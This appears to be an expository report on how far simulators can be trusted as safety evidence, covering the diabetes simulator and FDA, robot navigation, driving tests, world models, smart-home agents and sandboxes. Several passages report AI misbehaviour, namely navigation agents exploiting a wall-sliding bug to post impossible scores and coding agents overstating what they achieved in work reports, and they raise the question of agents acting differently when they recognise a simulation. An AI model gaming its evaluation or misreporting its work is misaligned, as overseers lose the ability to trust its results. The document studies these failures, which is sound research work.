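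Neither version modelled how a person's response to insulin changes during the day, so identical meals at breakfast, lunch and dinner produced identical glucose curves. Visentin found no virtual patient whose responses matched one real person's at both breakfast and dinner. *UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* (Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues, 2018) presented a version that reproduces the variation seen in clinical data, including the overnight rise in glucose.

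Some researchers use other versions of the simulator, and some cite FDA's decision for programs that FDA never reviewed. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* describes the simulator as approved by FDA, but its experiments ran on Simglucose, an open-source reimplementation with 30 virtual patients. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies for Patients* used a commercial version that has 33 patients and still leaves out daily changes in insulin's effect.

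### Why it was reasonable as a screen

The FDA's decision to accept the simulator still looks right, despite the simulator's serious flaw. The agency only had to decide whether an algorithm was safe enough to try on a few people in hospital. For that, the simulator had to be no worse than animal tests, which is a much lower standard than predicting each patient's glucose. Kovatchev and colleagues argue that 300 varied virtual patients represent the differences between people better than a small animal trial does, and allow harsher tests. They offer no measurements to support this, but it is plausible, since a handful of dogs or pigs can't represent both a child who is sensitive to insulin and an adolescent who is not.

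Most importantly, closely supervised human trials came next. In the hospital stays that Visentin analysed, staff took blood every 30 minutes after meals, and every 15 minutes if glucose was low or about to be. If the algorithm gave too much insulin, someone could stop the pump and give the patient sugar.

A simulator used as a screen can be useful at an error rate that would be unacceptable in a final test. In an invented example, 40 of 100 candidate algorithms are dangerous, and the simulator rejects 36 of those along with 3 of the 60 safe ones. Of the 61 that pass, 4 are dangerous, a false clearance risk of 6.6%. That is too high for unsupervised overnight use at home. But if a hospital trial then catches three of the four and rejects none of the safe ones, the risk falls to 1 in 58, or 1.7%, before longer trials begin. This calculation relies on the trial catching what the simulator misses,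 and a short trial in calm conditions may miss some of the same problems.

According to the University of Virginia, the simulator cut several years of early development to six months. The later stages of testing remained. JDRF's *First U.S. Outpatient Artificial Pancreas Trial Gets FDA Approval* records the move out of hospital, and in January 2016 UVA Health's *Pioneering artificial pancreas to undergo final tests* announced two more long trials in everyday life. FDA authorised Control-IQ, a commercial system based on the Virginia group's work, in December 2019, nearly twelve years after it had accepted the simulator.

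### Matching the evidence to the risk

In 2008 the FDA had no general method for deciding how much evidence a simulator needs. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published one for medical devices, the V&V 40 standard, in 2018. The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) builds on it. A company using the method starts with the question of interest, which is the decision it has to make about the device. It then defines the context of use: what the model will calculate and under which conditions, and what other evidence will inform the decision.

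The next step is to assess the model's risk, which has two parts. Model influence is how much the decision depends on the model compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how much harm would follow if the decision were wrong. Higher risk requires stronger evidence that the code is correct, the inputs are sound, and the results match reality in conditions close to the intended use. The company sets targets for this evidence in advance, then collects it and judges whether it is adequate.

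Suppose a company has changed its dosing algorithm and wants to know whether the new version keeps adults out of dangerously low glucose overnight. The consequence of a wrong answer is severe, since the customers will be asleep. The influence of the simulator depends on what else the company has:

| | Low influence | High influence |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the simulation | Supplements a six-month trial of the new version in 200 people | Replaces that trial |
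| If the simulator is wrong | The trial will probably reveal the problem | Customers may be the first to find out |
| Checks on the program | Standard tests of the code | The same, plus proof that shorter time steps don't change the results |
| Comparison with real patients | Published comparisons covering similar nights | New data from the intended users, including nights after exercise or alcohol, against error limits set beforehand |

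The entries are illustrative, because neither the standard nor FDA prescribes numbers. The requirement in the last cell could be very demanding. To show at 95% confidence that the false clearance risk is below 1%, the company would need about 300 people for whom the simulator predicted a safe night, and none of them could have had an unsafe one. That study would nearly amount to the clinical trial the company hoped to avoid. The effort makes sense mainly if the same simulator can be used to test many later algorithms, each of which would have to stay within the conditions tested.

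By this method, the simulator's influence in April 2008 was close to the maximum, because FDA had no other preclinical evidence about the algorithm. Staff at the bedside limited the consequence of a mistake. If the developers had used the same simulations to seek approval to sell the algorithm for home use, the influence would have been the same but the consequence would have been far worse.

### The rules up to 2026

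American law has since moved further from animal testing. In December 2022 Congress recognised non-animal methods as a possible basis for starting human trials of drugs. On 21 September 2026 the FDA issued a rule that replaces terms such as "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in its regulations for drugs and biological products. Nexithon Technologies' *FDA Renamed 'Animal' Out of the Rulebook. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) notes that the new definition includes computer modelling. One motive is cost, since testing a typical antibody drug takes 144 monkeys at up to $50,000 each, or up to $7.2 million in total, according to FDA figures quoted in the same piece.

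The rule doesn't make any particular simulator acceptable. FDA (2026) states that the rule neither bans animal studies nor changes the standard of evidence. The agency released a database of 25 past uses of alternative methods with it, which should help developers see what evidence has been sufficient. The artificial pancreas is a device, so these drug regulations don't apply to it.

The rules for simulators that learn from data are less settled. According to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*, the 2023 guidance covers models based on physics or known mechanisms, but not standalone machine learning. A neural network trained on patients' sensor records to predict glucose would fall outside it, even if it predicted low glucose better than the Padova equations. In January 2025 FDA published draft guidance on AI models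 that support decisions about drugs and biological products. The draft also uses the concepts of context of use, model influence and decision consequence, but it doesn't cover devices.

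## Why driving and robotics demand real-world evidence

The diabetes simulator mainly has to predict one quantity, blood glucose, over several hours. A simulator for a car or robot has to simulate what the cameras record, how the tyres grip and what nearby people do next, many times a second. An early error changes the machine's next move and everything after it. Regulators accept simulated driving as evidence, but they also want tests on tracks and public roads.

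### What is hard to simulate

Contact between objects is abrupt, so a small error in position can change the outcome. If a robot's gripper closes a few millimetres too far to the left, it may knock a mug over instead of lifting it. A simulator that is accurate only to a centimetre can therefore predict the wrong result. Most simulators also simplify the forces between touching objects to run fast enough.

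Friction is easy to write down but hard to know. On a level road, a car that brakes as hard as it can needs a distance of

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is its speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ measures the grip between tyre and road. At 50 km/h the car stops in about 14 metres if μ is 0.7, a typical value for dry asphalt, and in 28 metres if μ is 0.35. Rain, wet leaves and worn tyres all change μ, and nobody has measured it on every street corner.

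Simulated sensor data can look right to a person and still differ from real data in ways that affect how well a neural network detects pedestrians. For example, a simulated laser scanner may return fewer points from each object than a real one.

People are probably the hardest part to simulate, because they react to the machine. A driver who sees an automated car hesitate may decide to go first. A simulator can replay recorded traffic, but the recorded drivers won't react to the tested car. The alternative is a model of human behaviour, which needs its own validation.

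### Robots that slid along simulated walls

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong et al., 2019) measured how well simulated navigation predicts a real robot's performance. It used Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces that had hosted a research competition that year. The researchers trained nine agents in simulation to reach a point at a given distance and direction by turning 30 degrees, moving forward 25 centimetres or stopping. They arranged cardboard obstacles in a laboratory room in three layouts, scanned each layout to make a simulated copy, and ran every agent over the same routes in the room and in simulation. The real runs took 40.5 hours and the simulated runs less than a minute.

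Nearly every agent reached its goal almost every time in the simulator, but success rates on the robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship.

Much of the problem came from how Habitat handled collisions. A simulated agent that hit a wall slid along it, whereas the real robot has bump sensors that stop it on contact. The scoring program measured the straight line between the agent's old and new positions, which could pass through the wall. Agents learned to use these shortcuts in training, and some of their measured paths were shorter than the shortest possible one.

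Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off and tested the same nine agents again. The path score in this table is zero for a failed journey and, for a successful one, the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken.

| | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with reality, success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation with reality, path score | 0.603 | 0.875 |
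| Pairs of agents in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |
| Average simulated path score (0.57 on the robot) | 0.67 | 0.52 |

The improvement is large, but 0.844 probably overstates how well the corrected simulator matches reality. Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of settings and kept the one that best matched the real-world results of these nine agents in this one room. Nine agents is also a very small sample, so the usual 95% interval around 0.844 is wide, running from about 0.41 to 0.97.

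They also varied the random error in the agent's movements. The simulator predicted best with no such error, even though real robots move imprecisely. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their model of the error was wrong. If so, including movement error but modeling it inaccurately made the simulator worse than leaving it out.

Six years later the same setting was still distorting results. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf, 2025) studied agents that have to find the place shown in a photograph. Habitat allows sliding by default. Most teams switch it off, but one had reported strong results for a small, simple network with it on. Monaci and colleagues trained and tested that design with sliding and again without it, and its success rate fell from 83.6% to 31.7%. A larger design, whose vision network had already learned to compare images, fell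 only from 90.5% to 81.7%. The gap between the two designs was therefore 50 percentage points without sliding, but only about 7 with it.

Monaci and colleagues used no real robots, so their figures show how much a result can depend on one setting, not how well either design would work in a house. They also found that sliding helped with training, so a simulator that is too unrealistic for testing can still be useful for training. In tests without sliding, an agent of the simple design succeeded 54.6% of the time if it had trained with sliding and 31.7% if it had trained without it.

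Graders can also be too lenient. Benchmarks for robot arms usually check only where the objects are at the end. *MANGO* (Valle, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated robots that dropped an object beside a cabinet door and then pushed it inside by closing the door, which counted as a success. The team generated separate checks for each step, such as opening the door and picking up the object. These checks found about as many failures as the end-state checks, but also showed which step had gone wrong.

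### Simulated crossings on a test track

Soon after Kadian and colleagues, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) made a similar comparison for driving. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, they built a detailed simulated copy of a test track in Concord, California. In their scenario, a car running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian steps into the road, hesitates and walks on. A program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. In about 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases, the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which counted as unsafe.

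Fremont and colleagues chose seven of these cases to repeat with a real car and a dummy on a motorised platform. Two had been unsafe in simulation, three had been safe but had settings close to those of unsafe cases, and two had been comfortably safe. It took eight people half a day to set up the equipment, and another half-day for the runs:

| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track | Total runs |
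|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Safe in simulation | 1 | 14 | 15 |

On the track, 62.5% of the runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. For cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% of the track runs were also safe.

The 62.5% measures how well the simulator finds real failures. The other three runs were false alarms, and each took 10 to 15 minutes of track time. A simulator can be very useful even when this share is far below 100%, because if the real failure rate were also about 2%, running eight randomly chosen cases would have had an 85% chance of finding nothing.

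The 93.3% measures how far a simulated pass can be trusted. The remaining one run in 15 is the false clearance risk. This kind of error is more serious because a developer who trusted the simulator would have had no reason to test that case on the track. In the run that went wrong, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, although the simulated distance had been 5.85 metres. One failure in 15 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a risk as high as 32%, and the evidence is even weaker because the 15 runs repeated only five cases. But ten of the runs came from cases chosen because they were close to unsafe ones, so the risk over ordinary crossings may be lower than one in 15.

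Even across five runs of the same crossing, the smallest distance between car and dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Some of this variation came from the test equipment, because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. To separate such errors from faults in the simulator, Fremont and colleagues took the dummy's actual timing from four track runs and simulated each run again. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator handled a slight slope badly. At the worst point, the simulated and real paths differed by 5 to 11 units, where one unit is a metre of distance or a second of delay. Repeated simulations differed from each other by only 1 to 4 units. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the simulator was good enough for choosing track tests but not for deriving guarantees about the real car.

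The track test also left out how pedestrians react to the car. The dummy moved in a straight line whatever the car did, whereas a real pedestrian might have jumped back or waved the car on. Only tests among real people can show how they respond, but dangerous moments are so rare on public roads that a developer may wait a long time to see one.

### Virtual tests in vehicle regulation

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) includes criteria for judging results from "virtual toolchains", the simulation software behind a manufacturer's safety claims. The regulation governs EU approval of fully automated vehicles that work in a predefined area, drive a fixed route or park themselves. It is still in force, in a version dating from March 2026. The manufacturer must also state the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive, including places, weather, times of day and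 traffic. These conditions are the vehicle's operating envelope, which the simulator's envelope has to cover.

Assessors call the check on the simulator a credibility assessment. Like the FDA's method for medical devices, it is done for a stated use and covers the code, the inputs and how well the simulator's output matches measured data. It generally also covers whether the people running the simulator are competent.

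On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports separate votes on identical rules under two agreements. Members of the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals, so a car approved in one country can be sold in the others. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, has no mutual acceptance of approvals. UNECE (2026), the UN body that hosts the forum, lists the 1958 version as Regulation 185.

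The secretary of the working party behind the rules expected them to enter into force in January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a much earlier date, about a month after the vote. January seems more likely for the 1958 version, because new regulations under that agreement normally can't take effect for six months.

Under the rules, manufacturers must show that their virtual tools meet credibility criteria, and must support their case with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. The vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the company's safety management, its safety case and reports from vehicles in service. They don't define a list of simulated tests that would be sufficient. A safety case is a structured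 argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its declared conditions. A simulator's verdict can support one step of that argument, and monitoring after launch gives the authorities a chance to find out if that step was wrong.

Assessors may also run virtual tests themselves to confirm a manufacturer's claims. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposed explanation of the draft UN text, says these tests should stay within the scope and capability of the simulation software. A workshop in May 2026 discussed extending virtual testing to other vehicle rules. According to UNECE's summary, *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026), most participants wanted to start from the text on automated driving, but they still had to agree on how to treat uncertainties, how large the safety margins should be and which levels of credibility to recognise.

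### When the simulator is a learned video model

Some developers now replace the conventional driving simulator with a world model, a network trained on recorded driving to generate the next moments of video after each action. The driving program under test, called the policy, receives this video and chooses its next action, and the cycle repeats until the policy completes the drive or crashes.

Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, argue that the world model then needs testing as much as the policy does. Their main worry is what they call the action-coverage gap. From its recordings, a world model learns

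p(o′ | o, a)

which is the probability of the next observation o′, given the current observation o and the action a. The recordings come mostly from human drivers, so the estimate is reliable only for actions that people often take in that situation. Few people steer towards a parked lorry at 80 km/h. If a faulty policy does so, the network has little data on what should follow, and it might generate a lorry that fades away or an empty lane. The model is therefore least reliable for strange and dangerous actions, which are the ones a safety test most needs to judge.

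Oefinger and colleagues go as far as calling the sim-to-real gap of such models immeasurable, since no recording exists of the futures they invent. That seems too strong. Testers can't measure the gap for every possible future, but they can drive a real car through a sample of the same situations and compare the results. The top level of the ladder that Oefinger and colleagues propose requires a comparison of this kind:

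| Level | What the developer has to show | What a simulated pass is then worth |
|---|---|---|
| L0: generation quality | The video looks realistic and stays coherent | Nothing as evidence |
| L1: response to actions | Different commands lead to correspondingly different video | Still nothing, since the response may be physically wrong |
| L2: declared envelope | Within stated conditions and a stated length of video, responses match reality; the system detects and refuses anything outside | It holds within those limits |
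| L3: attributable failures | Testers can tell whether the world model or the policy caused a failure | The same, but failures at the edge no longer go unnoticed |
| L4: measured transfer | Results in the world model correlate with real results inside the envelope | It counts as evidence of safety |

Each level of the ladder requires the ones below it. Oefinger and colleagues drew on existing standards for simulators and road vehicles to build the ladder, and they offer it as a first proposal. They have not yet shown that the levels are sufficient or in the right order.

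They did apply the lower levels to two public world models for driving, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). For 400 recorded scenes, each model received a command, such as a left curve or a stop, and generated a video. A separate network then inferred the car's manoeuvre and path from the video. On real recordings, that network's estimate of the path was off by 0.77 metres on average.

Vista produced better-looking video than Epona but followed commands less accurately, so a developer who chose by appearance would have picked the worse model for following actions. On a standard measure of the distance between generated and real footage, Vista scored 151.3 against Epona's 159.4, and on a variant more sensitive to unnatural motion it scored 51.6 against 86.1 (lower is better on both). But Vista carried out the commanded manoeuvre only 33% of the time, compared with 54% for Epona and 12.5% for a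 random choice. Its path was on average 4.56 metres from the commanded one, compared with 2.35 metres for Epona.

This comparison covers only two models, and it wasn't perfectly even, because Oefinger and colleagues scored Vista on videos that others had already generated but ran Epona themselves through a converter. The finding can't show how often the quality of a model's video differs from the quality of its response, but it does show that good video doesn't guarantee a good response.

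Both models also drifted away from the command as the video went on. Vista's average error stayed within half a lane's width for 1.6 seconds and Epona's for 3.2 seconds. In one of the crossings that Fremont and colleagues tested, the pedestrian walked for 4.5 seconds and then hesitated for another 2.7. Neither model could have kept its average error within half a lane for those 7.2 seconds. These measurements compare the generated path with the command rather than with the movement of a real car, so they only partly meet L2. Oefinger and colleagues did not test L3 or L4.

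### Ranking policies and certifying a failure rate

World models can still be useful for choosing between policies. Oefinger and colleagues cite WorldGym, which Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues built in 2025 to test robot arms, as an example of simulated rankings that track real ones. Choosing by simulated score would also have worked with the corrected Habitat simulator, where the agent with the best path score in simulation (0.70) also had the best score on the robot (0.74).

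A regulator has to decide whether any of the policies is safe enough, and for that the order is not sufficient. Here are three invented policies that drive through the same kind of difficult crossing, where the limit is 10 collisions per 10,000 crossings:

| Policy | Simulated collisions per 10,000 | Real collisions per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20 |
| B | 4 | 40 |
| C | 8 | 80 |

All three policies pass in simulation but exceed the limit in reality, even though the simulator ranks them correctly and the correlation between simulated and real figures is exactly 1. Correlation doesn't change when every simulated figure is too low by the same factor.

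Multiplying the simulated figures by ten works for a new policy only if the factor stays the same, and it may not if the policy fails in a different way or has learned to exploit the simulator. In Kadian and colleagues' experiment, no single correction would have fixed the simulated scores of two agents. One scored 0.58 on the robot, 0.80 in the simulator with sliding and 0.44 without it. The other scored 0.59 on the robot, 0.64 in the simulator with sliding and 0.58 without it.

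EU law calls a risk unreasonable if it is greater than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. This comparison is harder than it looks because the human crash rate comes from real roads. If the automated car's rate comes from a simulator, the simulator's errors affect only that rate and can't cancel out. Simulating the human driver as well would make the two rates comparable, but only if the model of the human makes realistic mistakes.

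L4 of the ladder has the same weakness because it requires only a correlation as evidence. A correlation is enough to select the best of several policies, but to certify a failure rate, testers also need the false clearance risk, which Zhan and colleagues measured for household devices.

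## Smart-home agents tested in simulation and then by camera

To measure the risk of false clearance, Zhan and colleagues gave the same commands to a simulated home and a real one. They are concerned about devices such as space heaters, but they used lamps because nobody can safely test a false clearance on a heater. Lamps are also much quicker to test than cars, and a researcher can switch a lamp on and off hundreds of times without endangering anyone.

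### How the simulated home grades an agent

*SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator built to test language-model agents on 600 household tasks, such as turning off the kitchen lights when the dishwasher finishes. The agent issues commands modelled on Matter, an industry standard for smart-home devices, and can look up the resulting state. In tasks that change the home, a program then compares the final state with the goal and returns a pass or a fail.

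The brightness of a simulated room, in lux, is

L = b + 500 × n

where b is the natural light and n is the number of ordinary lamps switched on. SimuHome recomputes this every tenth of a second and ignores the previous value. A room with 50 lux of daylight and one lamp therefore drops from 550 to 50 lux in a single step. Seo and colleagues call their equations a simplified model for evaluating agents, and do not present them as accurate physics.

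An agent can also ask a dimmable lamp to change gradually, and then the agent's score depends on when the program checks the lamp. In one group of 50 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 told lamps to take two or three seconds to change, although nobody had asked for a gradual change. The program checked immediately and passed 44% of the tasks. When Seo and colleagues had it wait three seconds, it passed 62%, or nine more tasks, with no change in what the agent did.

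### Qualifying the camera

The real home ran Home Assistant, an open-source program that controls devices from many manufacturers. In the main trials the commands came from a fixed plan, so the lamps were sent the same commands in the simulated and real runs. After each command, Zhan and colleagues waited a set time, only 0.05 seconds in some trials, then checked both the software's record of the lamp and the camera's view of it.

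In each session, Zhan and colleagues measured the image brightness with the lamp on and off to check that the camera could tell the two states apart. The difference had to be at least 10 units and at least 20 times the typical scatter between frames. As an invented example, suppose the brightness is 180 with the lamp on and 60 with it off, with a scatter of 2. The difference is 120 and only 40 is required, so the camera passes, and readings above the midpoint, also 120, count as lit. In a sunlit room the two values might be 205 and 190. With the same scatter, the camera would fail the check and the test could not give a verdict. Sessions at dusk and at midday did fail such checks, and Zhan and colleagues left them out of their estimates.

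### Four meanings of success

SimuHome passed all 240 trials with real lamps on all four properties that Zhan and colleagues checked. The real home gave four different results:

| Property | What the test asks | False clearances in 240 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Does the software already record the new state when the command finishes? | 240 |
| Reported state | Does the software record it after the set delay? | 20 |
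| Observable effect | Does the camera show it after the set delay? | 42 |
| Settled effect | Has the change happened once everything has settled? | 0 |

The false clearance risk for "success" could therefore be 0%, 8%, 17.5% or 100%, depending on which property it refers to. In at least 22 trials, the software had already recorded the new state while the camera still showed the old one.

The 17.5% failure rate depends on the delays used in the trials, so it does not estimate how often lamps fail in ordinary use. All 42 failures followed a command to switch off, at delays of up to about a quarter of a second. Trials with more short delays would have produced a higher rate, and trials with only long delays might have produced no failures.

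The simulator's verdict was always right for settled effect, which may be all most owners care about. But a session counted only if its settled control checks agreed, so a lamp that never responded might have invalidated the session instead of appearing as a failure. The lack of errors is therefore good evidence about lamps that are working normally, but gives little idea of how often lamps are unplugged, broken or out of reach of the network.

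### One lamp after 100 milliseconds

The difference is clearest in a small pilot, where an agent sent the command to turn off a lamp and the test checked the result 100 milliseconds later. SimuHome passed all five such trials in the pilot's test set. The home's software usually agreed, but the camera showed the lamp still lit in all five. Once everything had settled, all five passed.

Many smart bulbs fade by design. A help page from the bulb manufacturer WiZ, *Why do different rooms seem to behave differently*, gives default fades of up to two seconds in living rooms and up to five seconds when lights go off in corridors. If a lamp fades evenly over 0.6 seconds and the camera readings run from 180 down to 60, as in the example above, the reading after 0.1 seconds is 160, which still counts as lit. It falls below 120 only after 0.3 seconds. SimuHome's equation turns the lamp off immediately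 unless the agent requests a fade.

A tenth of a second of extra light does no harm, but an agent that checks too early may repeat a command or tell the owner that a heater is off before it is. The software's record can also be wrong for much longer. When someone switched on a television without using Home Assistant, the software kept recording the television's old state for about 160 seconds or more in the two cases that Zhan and colleagues could time cleanly. The software also recorded too many changes from a door sensor. Opening and closing the door 20 times should have produced 40 changes of state, but it recorded 85.

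### Predicting which passes will fail

Zhan and colleagues also tried to predict false clearances. They grouped their early trials by property, by type of command (such as on or off) and by path, meaning the chain of devices involved. For each group they estimated the risk as

r = (k + ½) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of passes and k is how many of them failed in the real home. Eight failures in ten passes give a risk of 77%, and none in ten gives 4.5%. The added half prevents a small sample from producing a forecast of exactly 0 or 100%.

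They then locked this risk profile and tested it on a path with no earlier physical measurements, in which a real door sensor triggers a real lamp. The passes on this path came from Home Assistant running with virtual devices, not from SimuHome. The test therefore measures how well the profile predicts failures when real devices replace virtual ones, which is narrower than testing whether it can correct SimuHome.

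To mark the forecasts, they used the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the lamp fails and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. These are the scores for predicting the camera's verdict:

| Forecast | First 3 sessions (36 trials) | 8 controlled sessions (96 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% risk for every pass | 0.191 | 0.317 |
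| Rate for the path and delay only | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Timing lookup for each device | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| Locked risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |

Trusting every pass was the worst policy. In all eleven sessions, the profile also beat the path-only forecast, which ignores the property under test. Much of this advantage probably comes from separating "on" from "off", since almost any forecast that separates them will beat one that averages them.

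The lookup, the more serious competitor to the profile, stores how long each device took to respond to each kind of command. The profile scored better in the first three sessions, although the difference could have been chance. The lookup scored better in seven of the next eight, when curtains controlled the daylight. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the lookup works best when conditions stay constant, while the profile works better when they change. The results fit that explanation, but three sessions in changing light are too few to establish it. The lookup is probably the better choice for someone who can measure the devices in their own home and expects stable conditions.

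Eleven wins out of eleven is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If the eight controlled sessions were independent, the chance of winning them all by luck would be 1 in 256. But they all took place on one day in one home, and six of them produced exactly the same outcomes in all twelve trials.

### Agents that choose their own commands

A live agent's simulated and real results can differ because the agent acted differently. Zhan and colleagues therefore required at least 80% of an agent's runs to match the planned scenario before calculating a false clearance risk.

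An agent that plans before acting matched in all 32 physical trials. Its results resembled the fixed plan's, with 32 false clearances for completion, 4 for reported state, 12 for observable effect and none for settled effect. The 12 may be an undercount, because the camera took its image 0.4 to 0.7 seconds late and some lamps could have gone dark by then.

The other agent, which alternates between reasoning and acting, matched in 23 of 32 trials. In six it did something else, and in three it did nothing. It failed the same trials when Zhan and colleagues repeated the session, so they reported no risk for it. In separate simulated runs, the same kind of agent matched every time after they connected it to Grok 4.5 through xAI's servers. The switch changed the model, provider and serving software together, so it doesn't show which caused the improvement.

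### Why a second simulator added nothing

One simulator can give a false clearance, so an obvious safeguard is to require a pass from two. Zhan and colleagues tried this by adding a simulator that Siriweera, Rangila and colleagues built mainly to generate data for research on home security, energy and health (*S5-HES Agent*, 2026). Language models set up its simulated homes, but a separate engine produces the events, and Zhan and colleagues used that engine directly. They compared both simulators with the stored results of 160 real trials.

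The simulators never disagreed on a case that both could judge. S5-HES advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, so it abstained from the 40 cases with a delay of 0.05 seconds. For observable effect, the results were:

| Rule for clearing a case | Cases cleared | False clearances | False clearance risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimuHome passes it | 160 | 30 | 18.75% |
| S5-HES passes it | 120 | 21 | 17.5% |
| Both pass it | 120 | 21 | 17.5% |
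| Either passes it | 160 | 30 | 18.75% |

Requiring agreement between the simulators lowered the risk by 1.25 percentage points only because it removed 40 of the 160 cases. On the remaining 120, SimuHome alone had the same 21 false clearances. For reported state, false clearances fell from 20 in 160 to none in 120, but all 20 had occurred at a delay of 0.05 seconds. A tester could have obtained the same result with SimuHome alone by excluding cases at that delay. Abstaining was correct for S5-HES, since its clock is too coarse for the question, but it doesn't show that S5-HES can detect a fault.

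Software engineers found a similar problem decades ago. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, without discussing it with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran a million tests. Every version was right more than 99% of the time, but several versions failed on the same test much more often than they would have by chance, and on some tests eight failed together.

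Language models that grade other models' answers also share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate the number of independent judges that a panel is worth as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are worth about 3.5. Three leading models from different companies were individually more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If two simulators make exactly the same errors, ρ is 1 and the pair is worth one simulator.

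A second simulator can still be useful. Chemists learned a great deal from the disagreements between coupled cluster and Monte Carlo. A home simulator that modelled network delays and fading lamps might have disagreed with SimuHome. Zhan and colleagues tested only one pair of simulators, on simple lamp commands.

### Two sites with no false clearances

Zhan and colleagues repeated a basic version of the test, running 120 trials in an office and 80 in a second home. They found no false clearances for completion, reported state or settled effect. At the original home, completion had failed in all 240 trials, so even a 100% failure rate in one building may not apply to another.

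They attribute the difference to how devices report their state. Home Assistant's *MQTT Light*, the documentation for one common type of connection, describes two methods. The software can wait for the lamp to confirm a change, or it can use "optimistic mode" and record the change as soon as it sends the command. The lamps in the repeat trials used confirmation. This presumably prevented failures because the command did not finish until the confirmation arrived. If the command had finished earlier, waiting for confirmation would only have delayed the record of the change.

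At the second home, Zhan and colleagues also measured optimistic records that ran 50 to 500 milliseconds ahead of the device. Home Assistant's *Classifying the Internet of Things* (2016) explains that a television with an infrared remote can't report its state, so the software has to assume each command worked. If something blocks the signal, the optimistic record stays wrong.

The cameras at both sites could not reliably time changes of less than a second, so the short-delay camera tests gave no verdict, and the property that had produced the 42 failures went untested there. Zhan and colleagues also did not try the risk profile or the live agents at either site. All the evidence on prediction comes from 132 trials in one home.

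### Beyond lamps

Success is similarly ambiguous in tests of other agents. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) attributes 235 (69%) of the misleading claims it found to agents overstating what they had achieved. One agent had to replace text boxes with drop-down menus. It changed one form, got the program to build and reported that all changes were in place, but other controls on the page still used text boxes. Its work would have passed a test that checked only whether the program built.

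*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) defines success as a condition on the state of the system after an action. If an agent records an invoice, the entry must exist with the right number and amount. A test that checks only for existence will pass an entry with the wrong amount, and one that runs before the entry becomes visible will wrongly report a failure. An agent's developer therefore has to specify what to check, where to look and how long to wait, even when no physical device is involved.

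The rates that Zhan and colleagues measured do not transfer in this way, because they depend on particular lamps, delays and software. Their method could in principle audit a learned world model, which would put into practice the top level of the ladder that Oefinger and colleagues proposed, but they have not tried this. In most of their trials a fixed plan issued the commands, so the study gives little evidence about whether an agent would choose different commands if it recognised that the home was simulated.

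## Software sandboxes and cyber ranges for AI agents

A software sandbox actually runs the agent's commands, usually inside a container, which is an isolated environment with its own files and programs. It therefore doesn't need an equation to calculate their effects, as SimuHome does to calculate whether a room goes dark. Its errors come from the grader, the files and accounts the agent starts with, and whatever the sandbox leaves out.

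*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes that a test can support a claim about deployment only as strongly as its weakest necessary piece of evidence. By this rule, perfect execution in a sandbox cannot make up for a poor grader. The rule sets only an upper limit on that support, because weaknesses can combine. If the starting state, the grader and the imitation of the outside world were each independently adequate 95% of the time, all three would be adequate at once only about 86% of the time.

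### From a bug report to a verdict

The best-known coding tests of this kind are SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues published in 2023, and SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset that OpenAI released with them in 2024. Each task comes from a problem that developers fixed in an open-source Python project.

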